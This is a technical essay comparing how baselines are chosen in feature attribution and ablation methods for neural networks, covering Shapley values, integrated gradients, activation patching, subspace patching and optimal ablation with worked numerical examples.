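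This can happen even when the features aren't perfect copies. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) examines the same model with features that are each 0 or 1 and match only some of the time. If they match 90% of the time and both are 1, the conditional credits are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, even though the model never uses x₂. The paper describes this as misleading.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They argue that people confuse observing a value with setting it. If we observe x₂, we learn something about x₁, but if we set the model's second input, the first stays as it was. They think dropping a feature should be like setting it, since the aim is to find out what the model does with its inputs.

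Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, arguing that treating related features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. The marginal version also runs the model on impossible cases. In our example, it pairs x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ that never occur with it. This is harmless when the model ignores x₂, but a neural network that uses both features may give arbitrary outputs for such pairs.

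The disagreement extends to what counts as an error in SHAP, the best-known package for computing these values. SHAP was designed around conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation. Aas and colleagues tried to make the approximation more accurate, while Janzing and colleagues think the marginal values were the right ones to use and that attempts to improve on them are mistaken.

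Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version is useful for a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, used each version to rank every applicant's features by importance, and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal credit is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. Still, it shows that a rejected applicant who wants to change the model's decision needs the marginal version, because improving a feature the model doesn't use won't help.

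Their second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a related group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out. A biologist choosing genes to test would want this. However, Chen and colleagues found that marginal values could also spread the credit over related genes if the model spread its weights over them. The biologist could therefore change the model instead of the baseline.

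A third approach uses knowledge of which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that changing one feature in the real world may change another. If x₁ causes x₂ in our example, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the credits are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, and the credits are (½, ½). The answer then depends on a fact about the world, but researchers often don't know the direction of causation.

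Researchers still haven't settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, compute marginal values by default. Convenience may be part of the reason, since the marginal version needs only a sample of ordinary cases, while the conditional version needs an estimate of how the missing features behave for every possible set of known ones.

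### Why attribution and ablation share a baseline problem

Integrated gradients and mean ablation look like different methods, but they give the same number when a researcher applies them to one component with the same baseline. Start with the component at its mean m and move it in a straight line to its actual activation h, leaving everything else in the network as it was. By completeness, the attributions to the component sum to

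f(h) − f(m)

This is also the effect of mean ablation: the normal output minus the output with the component at its mean.

For example, suppose the rest of the network computes h² from an activation h, whose mean is 1 and whose actual value is 3. The gradient is 2h, which averages 4 along the path from 1 to 3. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 8, the same as the mean ablation result of 9 − 1 = 8.

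McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used this identity to replace attribution patching, a popular shortcut that uses only the gradient at the actual activation. In the example above, the shortcut gives 6 × 2 = 12 instead of 8. Across five small transformers trained on brackets, the correlation between the shortcut's predictions and the measured effects of mean ablation ranged from −0.632 to 0.585. With 32-step integrated gradients, it was above 0.9995. On Pythia-70m, a small public language model, the correlations were 0.05 for the shortcut and 0.98 for integrated gradients. McCann notes that the close match follows from the mathematics, so it confirms that the calculation is accurate but not that anyone has understood the network.

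The same argument works for other baselines. Integrated gradients from zero gives the effect of zero ablation, and expected gradients over a component's activations gives the average effect of resample ablation. A reason to doubt zero as a baseline for one method is therefore a reason to doubt it for the other. A study can also change baselines partway through without pointing it out. *Thinking Sparks!* found important connections using integrated gradients with the activations on a second prompt as the baseline, then tested the attention heads it had found by setting them to zero. A head could pass one of these tests and fail the other even if both were done correctly.

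The identity holds only when one component changes at a time. In the earlier example of two workers packing boxes, integrated gradients from (0, 0) credited the workers with 3 of the 6 boxes, but removing only the workers would lose all 6. When several features change together, integrated gradients divides their joint effect among them, while ablating each one separately counts that effect more than once.

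### Problems with the typical case

An average isn't always typical. If a component's activation is −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the rest, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. If the next layer squares the activation, the output is 1 on every input, but mean ablation changes it to 0 and makes the component look important. Resampling leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the difference between −1 and +1 doesn't matter here.

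This example is a good reason to prefer resampling to the mean, but resampling can also produce unusual combinations, because a replacement value that is normal by itself may never occur with the values around it. Expected gradients has a similar problem, since a point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, unlike the images the model trained on. Defenders can correctly reply that any test of a component has to separate it from its usual surroundings, but this means that a baseline taken from real data doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

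Averaging can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example with two binary digits. The correct answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same, but the model returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. Suppose a false explanation says that the model returns the second digit. Causal scrubbing then replaces the first digit at random. This makes some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right, so the average loss doesn't change and the false explanation scores 100%.

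The post recommends checking the loss on each input instead of only the average, which would expose the error. Commenters also suggested choosing the allowed replacements that make the explanation look worst. One reply defended averages for some purposes. A model may contain random noise that affects individual answers but not its overall performance, and checking every answer would penalise an explanation for leaving that noise out. Letting errors cancel in this way may be reasonable when explaining why a model performs well on average, but not when explaining why it gave a particular answer.

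The most basic objection is that someone still has to choose the distribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether averaging over baselines has "simply postponed the problem". The Python feature shows how the effect of mean ablation can depend on which set of text defines the typical value. Suppose the feature's activation is 8 on Python code and 0 on other text. Its mean over Python prompts is 8, so replacing its activation with that mean leaves it unchanged on Python code. If only 5% of a general collection of text is Python, the mean over that collection is 0.4, and using that mean instead removes nearly all of the activation.

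Supporters can answer that a population is easier to discuss as a baseline than a colour or a zero. Doctors can argue sensibly about whether to compare a patient with everyone in the hospital or with people of the same age, and they can check who is in each group. But the training data doesn't determine which group they should choose. If a 70-year-old has a high predicted risk, a comparison with all patients attributes much of it to age, while a comparison with other 70-year-olds attributes none of it to age. The same happens with each further characteristic the doctors match on, until the comparison patient differs only in the feature they want to study.

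## Third view: the baseline should differ in one respect only

People who hold the third view want every baseline to match the case it is compared with in everything except the factor under study. For example, a gardener testing a fertiliser can grow two plants from the same packet of seeds, in the same soil and light, and feed only one. The unfed plant is the baseline, and if the fed plant grows taller, the fertiliser is the likely reason.

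Matching matters for language models because even a short prompt carries several kinds of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The activations reflect that the text is in English, concerns the Colosseum and states a location. Zeroing a component can spoil the answer by disturbing any of these. If the researcher instead gives the component its activation from "The Louvre is in", only the information about the landmark changes. To test for information about the language, the researcher would use an Italian version of the original sentence.

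A matched prompt is also an input the model can handle. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping a word for a similar one, and adding random noise to its embedding. They gave GPT-2 sentences like the one about Ann and Ben, and measured the attention of the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name into the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way, with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as hiding the information. In a separate test of factual recall, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as swapping did.

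Testers use the same reasoning when they study a model's behaviour with counterfactual prompts. Researchers can go further by swapping one component at a time inside a network.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure with the Eiffel Tower as the "clean" prompt and the Colosseum as the "corrupted" one:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
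2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record how much higher it scores "Paris" than "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the scores again.
4. Repeat step 3 for each component.

Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points above "Rome" in the clean run and 4 points below it in the corrupted run. If patching one component brings "Paris" to 2 points above, it has restored 6 of the 8 points lost to the corruption, or 75%.

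Researchers use these steps, called denoising, to try to restore the clean answer in a corrupted run. They can also insert an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the answer breaks, which is called noising. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising shows whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising shows whether the activation is necessary to keep it.

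The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 when the model is right. The table shows how much the output changes when a researcher patches only A.

| How the output depends on A and B | Restoring A | Breaking A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
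| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the output needs both components, restoring A doesn't change it because B still has its corrupted value. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That would be wrong here because A holds half of what the output needs. If either component is enough, breaking A doesn't change the output because B still works.

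Restoring one component can also be sufficient to recover an output even when that component depends on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's saved activation alone brings back "Prize", but the neuron could not have produced that activation without the head.

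### What later work changed

Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction and left the comparison to others. Heimersheim and Nanda then warned that the directions aren't mirror images, and explained the difference with cases like those in the table. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how far apart they are:

effect of breaking = effect of restoring + interaction

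The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It equals the clean output, minus the output with the component restored, minus the output with the component broken, plus the corrupted output. When the output requires both A and B, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Their experiments give the third view some of its best support. The interaction tends to shrink when the two prompts produce similar activations, so the two directions should give similar results for such prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of attention heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the task with Ann and Ben, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation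 with unrelated names was 0.15.

Testing in only one direction can miss some heads. Breaking gives low scores to backup heads, which take over only when the main name movers fail. Restoring gives scores near zero to heads that are useful only while other heads are active. A researcher who wants to find both kinds has to run both tests, and may still miss effects that appear only when several components change together.

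### Patching measures a contrast and zeroing measures a level

Patching can also disagree with ablation. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components, and the model answers "yes" when the output is positive and "no" when it is negative. On the receiving input, each component is −1, so the output is −2. On the donor input, which supplies the replacement, each component is +4. The table shows the effect of replacing one component on the receiving input.

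| Replacement for one component | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +1 |
| Its average over the two inputs, 1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Its value on the donor input, 4 | +3 | +5 |

Patching either component turns "no" into "yes", but zeroing either one leaves the answer at "no". Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved the general rule for models whose components simply add up:

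change from patching = value on the donor − value on the receiver = 4 − (−1) = 5

change from zeroing = −(value on the receiver) = −(−1) = 1

Patching depends on how much a component's level differs between the two inputs, while zeroing depends on its level on one of them. A component can have a huge level that is the same on both inputs, or a small level on one input and a much larger level on the other.

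In the example, the answer survives zeroing because the output moves by only 1 point, when it needed to move by more than 2. The other component stays at −1 throughout, so this is not self-repair, in which other components compensate for a damaged one. An engineer who sees that patching a component reverses the answer but removing it barely matters could easily mistake the pattern for self-repair.

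Self-repair happens in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Recording the other components before and after the ablation can tell the two apart, because self-repair requires at least one of them to change.

Khemais also found the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. A marker in each prompt told the model whether the next symbol was the item to look up or a coded version of it. Patching one component between the two kinds of prompt reversed the answer in 85% of cases, while editing the component's weights to remove the same signal made 43% of the answers wrong. A researcher would therefore think the component more important after the first test than after the second. The exact rule assumes that changing one component leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in real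 networks.

Patching avoids the problem that biases cause for zero ablation, because a constant that a component adds on every input cancels out when the two runs are compared.

### Errors in gradient shortcuts

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It is the gradient shortcut that gave 12 instead of 8 in the earlier h² example.

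Such errors come mostly from how the later network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that look only at the component itself therefore miss most of the problem. Zhang and Wang add a term for the whole network's curvature:

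estimated change = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

In the h² example, moving h from 3 to 1 is a change of −2, the gradient at 3 is 6 and the curvature is 2. The original estimate is −12 and the curvature correction is +4, which gives −8. This is exact because the curvature of h² is constant. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, here 4/12, or about 0.33. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components that score above 0.3. In the language model Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

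The table shows the average error for the five most important components in each case, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error after dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | Shortcut | One correction | Five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
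| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

A single correction can overshoot badly, as it did for names in Pythia, and even five corrections barely help with Pythia's factual recall. The errors can also change which components researchers notice. One GPT-2 head in the known circuit for choosing names ranked 7th by patching, 27th by the shortcut and 12th after correction.

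A different shortcut measures how much each component adds directly to the output, without using gradients. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on two reward models, which score chatbots' answers to help train them. The resulting rankings of components had average correlations of −0.256 and −0.027 with the rankings from patching, so using them to choose which components to study would have been no better than picking at random.

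### Patching part of a representation

Researchers often think a model stores a feature as a direction in its activations, spread over many units. To test this, they patch only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how such a test can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

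Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit carries the input, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third does any work. Now suppose the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5, and a researcher patches the direction that mixes the first two units equally:

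1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) on the receiving input and (5, 0, 5) on the donor, a difference of (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch took a difference from a unit that nothing reads and moved half of it into the dormant second unit. The output is now what the donor input would give, so the direction appears to carry the input. But no input could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is 0 for every input. Patching part of the activation put the network in an off-distribution state, even though both inputs were ordinary.

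Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They trained a direction in one layer to encode the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that these are facts about how networks spread information over units, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They applied the same removal test to the third unit, which does the copying. Patching that unit moves the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 once the unreadable part of its direction is removed, so the test would reject the right answer too. Wu and colleagues also pointed out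 that the GPT-2 patches changed the model's final choice in at most 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so one that shifts nearly half the preference matters even if it can't change the choice alone.

The objection to the removal test is good, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole layer didn't push the output the same way. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the two at 18,221 places in six small models, and the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

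Much of the excess came from the training method, which kept rewarding directions for having larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of actually changing the input, the directions typically came within 3% of that effect at the last step before the output. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the feature. Comparing a direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole activation is a useful check, but it misses some cases. In the copying network, patching all three units gives 5, the same as patching the misleading direction.

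### Which pair differs in one respect

Even when researchers patch whole components, they miss those that handle what both prompts share, just as mean ablation missed the Python feature. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss a component that recognises political leaders in general, or one that makes the answer a country, even if the model depends on it completely.

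Changing only one thing is also harder than it looks. The correct completion of the prompt "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" is "Ann", the name that comes first. Here are three close alternatives.

| Names in order | Words changed | Answer | What changes about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, then Ann | 1 | Ben | The name and its position |
| Ben, Ann, then Ben | 2 | Ann | Its position only |
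| Ben, Ann, then Ann | 3 | Ben | The name only |

Someone who wants to know where the model stores the name should choose the last pair, because it changes only one property of the answer despite having the largest edit to the text. The smallest edit changes two properties.

This choice affects which components researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated mention of a name, they detected at most one of the three name movers in GPT-2. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, they found all three with almost every version of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component does, and a wider range of prompts for confirming a whole circuit. This advice is sensible, but researchers who follow it give up the one-factor comparison when they test their main claim.

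Some studies use existing pairs that were never closely matched. Nadaf patched between preferred and rejected answers, which suits reward models because people already collect such pairs to train them. But two answers to the same question can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and a component that responds to the difference might be tracking any of these.

Defenders of the third view can reply that these are reasons to choose pairs more carefully, and that a gardener can also get the soil wrong. But the gardener knows what soil is, whereas researchers usually judge how close two prompts are by reading them. The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured depends instead on how far the activations move, which researchers can learn only from the network itself.

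## Fourth view: the baseline should be computed from the model

Supporters of the fourth view want researchers to agree on what a neutral baseline should do, then have a computer find a value that does it. Researchers may be able to agree on this even if they can't agree on which value is neutral. Similarly, people who share an office could argue for years about the right temperature, but if they settle on whichever setting gets the fewest complaints, they only have to try the settings and count.

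Supporters of this view have good reasons to look for an alternative to baselines chosen by people. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist, and according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of data such as loan records rarely have one. People are also poor judges of what functions as an empty input for a network. For example, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle" when patches of an image were blacked out. A baseline computed from the model doesn't depend on people's judgment of what counts as empty.

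### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a model could have done a task without a given component. Their method replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, and M(X, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a. L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over the task's inputs. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson usually start from the component's mean and improve it in small steps, much as a network's weights are trained.

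They describe this as "in a certain sense" the canonical choice. Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a value with one that carries no information about the current input, so they all remove the same information. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the replacement value. The least damaging replacement should therefore give the best estimate of how much the removed information mattered.

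Some constant always achieves this minimum. Resampling, for example, amounts to picking a constant at random for each input. Its expected loss is the average of the losses from those constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

Li and Janson call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Suppose a model sees only two inputs, answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other with complete confidence, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Deletion removes the information that component carries. If the model adjusts sensibly, it then gives each answer a probability of one half, and the usual logarithmic loss is about 0.69. Spoofing supplies false information instead, as when a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input. The model then gives the wrong answer with complete confidence, and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can happen even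 when the inserted value is ordinary, so keeping a network on familiar inputs doesn't prevent it.

### What optimal ablation found

Li and Janson measured how important attention heads and other components in GPT-2 small are when the model chooses between two names. The table compares their method with three others. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from patching from prompts with different names.

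| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If this argument is right, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's close agreement with patching is encouraging, because patching's matched prompts are also meant to limit misleading information. Optimal ablation also works where matched prompts are hard to write. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one place, so the activations no longer line up.

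They then searched for circuits. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections and ablated the rest, the best circuit's loss was 88% lower with optimal ablation than with resampling, 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with matched prompts. The first two gaps are roughly what we would expect from the proof. The third is more informative, because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so can leave useful information in place.

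Researchers had already identified a circuit for this task by hand. When Li and Janson measured loss with the other methods, a computer search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less loss than the manual circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson suggest that a good circuit had scored badly under the older methods because of spoofing by the components outside it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuit was nearly right.

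The method also gave sharper results when they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They hid the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and restored a few layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability they recovered. When they hid the subject with random noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% at the last word. With an optimal constant, one group recovered 42.6%, while the average for a range of middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. They also replaced the later attention layers with constants to read off what the model would predict partway through. These predictions matched the final one more closely than those from the tuned lens, an established method that trains a separate translation for each layer.

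To check whether well-chosen constants could make almost any set of components perform the task, Li and Janson tested random circuits of a similar size. These had a loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for the circuit they had found, so the constants alone don't explain that circuit's performance.

A harder problem is that the constant may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. Yet GPT-2 has backup heads for this task, and optimal ablation will tend to find any value that activates one. It then measures how well the model could do without the main component rather than how much the model normally relies on it, as mean ablation did in the earlier backup example.

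### The best constant depends on the loss

Suppose a component outputs 0 three-quarters of the time and 10 the rest of the time, and we have to replace it with the single constant that best reproduces its output. The table compares three candidates.

| Constant | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | **2.5** | 10 |
| 2.5 | **18.75** | 3.75 | 7.5 |
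| 5 | 25 | 5 | **5** |

A different constant has the lowest error in each column, and no constant outside the table does better. With 0 as the baseline, the component has no effect on three quarters of inputs and an effect of 10 on the rest, while with 2.5 it has an effect on every input. Anyone who calls either constant canonical has to explain why the error measure it minimizes is the right one.

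The baseline also depends on the choice of inputs. If the component output 10 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, squared error would select 5, but absolute error would not select a single baseline, because every constant from 0 to 10 would have the same average error.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear, so mean ablation is a special case of their method. For their main experiments they used a different loss, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the original model's. They point out that comparing the probabilities with the correct answers instead can lead to very different results.

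A supporter could argue that the baseline should use the same loss that engineers trained the language model to minimise. This is a reasonable rule, but Li and Janson didn't always follow it. In their factual recall experiment, they used a loss based only on the probability of the right answer, to match earlier work. They also concede in their discussion of limitations that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is canonical.

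### How the baseline changes which explanation wins

Researchers often judge attribution methods by replacing the top-ranked pixels. This test needs its own baseline, as the comparison of image baselines showed. In one version, Deletion, they add up the model's scores as they replace more pixels, and a lower total is better. In another, Insertion, they start from an image made entirely of baseline values and add up the scores as they restore the pixels in the same order, and a higher total is better.

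In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 baselines. Some baselines were random noise, and others were a single colour, such as black or the dataset average. Some were made from the image itself, for example by shuffling its pixels, and the rest scrambled its patterns of light and dark at different scales. The ranking of methods under Deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline. Deletion rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer.

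Insertion looked steadier on ResNet-50, but for a bad reason, since about 80% of its score came from images that were off-distribution for the network. The test starts with only the baseline, so methods could score well by first restoring the pixels that most quickly made the image look normal again. Most of the Deletion score came from images closer to those the network was trained on. An earlier proposal was to subtract one score from the other, but Picard and colleagues found that the result also depended on the baseline.

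They argue that even a linear model has this instability, so it doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. For example, a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Ranking the features by weight puts x₁ first, while ranking them by weight times input puts x₂ first. The table gives the Deletion totals for two baselines.

| Feature removed first | Replace features with 0 | Lower features by 1 |
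|---|---|---|
| x₁ (largest weight) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 4 = **9** |
| x₂ (largest weight × input) | 3 + 0 = **3** | 7 + 4 = 11 |

The second method beats the first under the first baseline but loses to it under the other. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, when the baseline is zero, the best methods are those that rank features by weight times input. For a linear model, these include integrated gradients.

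For their second proof, they add random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature and conclude that the best methods rank features by weight alone. The proof has a sign error. This noise raises each feature by half a unit on average, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest Deletion total, the reverse of the order they give. Their broader claim still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but on both the weights and the inputs when features are set to zero.

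### Removing information without confusing the model

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information while keeping the image in distribution. They measure the first by how far the network's class scores shrink as the baseline replaces the image, and the second by how close the network's internal representation of the altered image is to that of the nearest training image. None of the 11 baselines did both well. Those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data.

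A program that fills gaps realistically doesn't always solve this. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion would remove the snow first, and the program would fill the gap with more snow. When the test removed the dog, the program might paint snow there too, adding to the evidence the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues therefore conclude that the baseline should depend on the model but not on the image.

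They compute such a baseline by adjusting an image until the activations feeding the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of its coarse and fine patterns at the dataset average and adjust only how those patterns line up. The images computed for nine networks were very different, which supports their claim that no single image serves as an empty input for every model. On ResNet-50, the computed baseline removed information more efficiently than existing baselines while staying closer to the training data.

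The new baseline improves on both measures, but partly because of how it is constructed. An image with zero activations can't be far from the training images if some of them also have small activations, and it is bound to produce weak class scores. Picard and colleagues don't show that rankings made with the new baseline are more accurate. They also note that the search may not find the best image.

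Their criterion also uses zero as a baseline again, this time for activations inside the network. In ResNet-50 these activations can't be negative, so zero can naturally be read as "no feature detected". In a vision transformer they can be negative, so zero is just another value. Even when all the activations are zero, the last layer's biases can favour some classes over others.

### Weighting baselines by how well they work

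Another approach keeps many baselines but gives the better ones more influence. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that expected gradients treats every baseline alike. Their method scores each baseline separately for each image:

1. Calculate integrated gradients from that baseline and rank the pixels.
2. Mask the top-ranked pixels until the model's score falls by half.
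3. Give the baseline a weight in inverse proportion to the number of pixels this took.

If one baseline needs 10 pixels and another needs 40, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With 5 to 10 baselines per image, this method improved the Deletion score by 24% to 35% on six image networks. On ResNet-50, the score fell from 0.045 to 0.029.

The improvement is unsurprising, because the weights favor baselines that do well on something very close to the Deletion test. The masking in step 2 also needs a value for the hidden pixels, which the algorithm takes as an input named "neutral", so the researcher still has to choose a neutral value, but at a different step. The 50% threshold is another choice, which Tran and colleagues defend by comparing it with the dose that kills half the animals in a toxicology study.

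Their other test avoids this circularity by checking how well the top-ranked pixels overlap with an outline of the object drawn by a person. The gains there were smaller, roughly 10% to 17%. But this test is valid only if the model relies on the object. For the husky classifier, an explanation that correctly highlighted the snow would score badly.

Weights can also come from outside the model. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy particle. They compared a baseline of zeros with averages over ten kinds of ordinary collision, weighted either equally or by how often each kind occurs. To test how well each baseline ranked the features, they retrained the network on only the top few. Both averages beat zeros until the network used about 15 features,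 and weighting by frequency did slightly better than weighting equally. The frequency weights have a physical meaning because they describe the mix of events a detector would record. Tran and colleagues' weights change from image to image, so explanations of two images may compare them with different mixtures.

### Choosing a neutral prediction

A last group of methods defines a neutral baseline by the model's output. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose a baseline at the point where the model's decision would change. If a bank approves loans above a certain score, the baseline applicant should have exactly that score, so the attributions explain why the real applicant was approved or rejected.

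Many different applicants can have the same score, though. The earlier loan model gave 2 points per unit of income and 3 per year in the job, so an applicant with 5 units and 2 years scored 16. If the bank approves anyone above 12, all three of these baselines are neutral:

| Baseline applicant | Score | Credit to income | Credit to job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 6, 0 years | 12 | −2 | +6 | 4 |
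| Income 3, 2 years | 12 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Income 0, 4 years | 12 | +10 | −6 | 4 |

As with the workers packing boxes, the baselines agree on the total but not on how to divide it, and here even the signs change. Having more features isn't the only cause. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a function of a single input that equals zero at 1, 2 and 3. The paper's solution averages over many baselines, each a mixture of the actual input and a default one, so someone still has to choose the default.

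Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a fairness rule that puts every feature of the baseline at the same percentile in the data, counting from the top for features that lower the score. If incomes were spread evenly from 0 to 6 and years from 0 to 4, the baseline would be the middle applicant in the table. The rule is sensible, but it is an assumption that doesn't come from the model. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. In tests that hid the top-ranked features and retrained the model, their baseline scored best on credit card data, while sampling baselines from the data scored best on artificial data.

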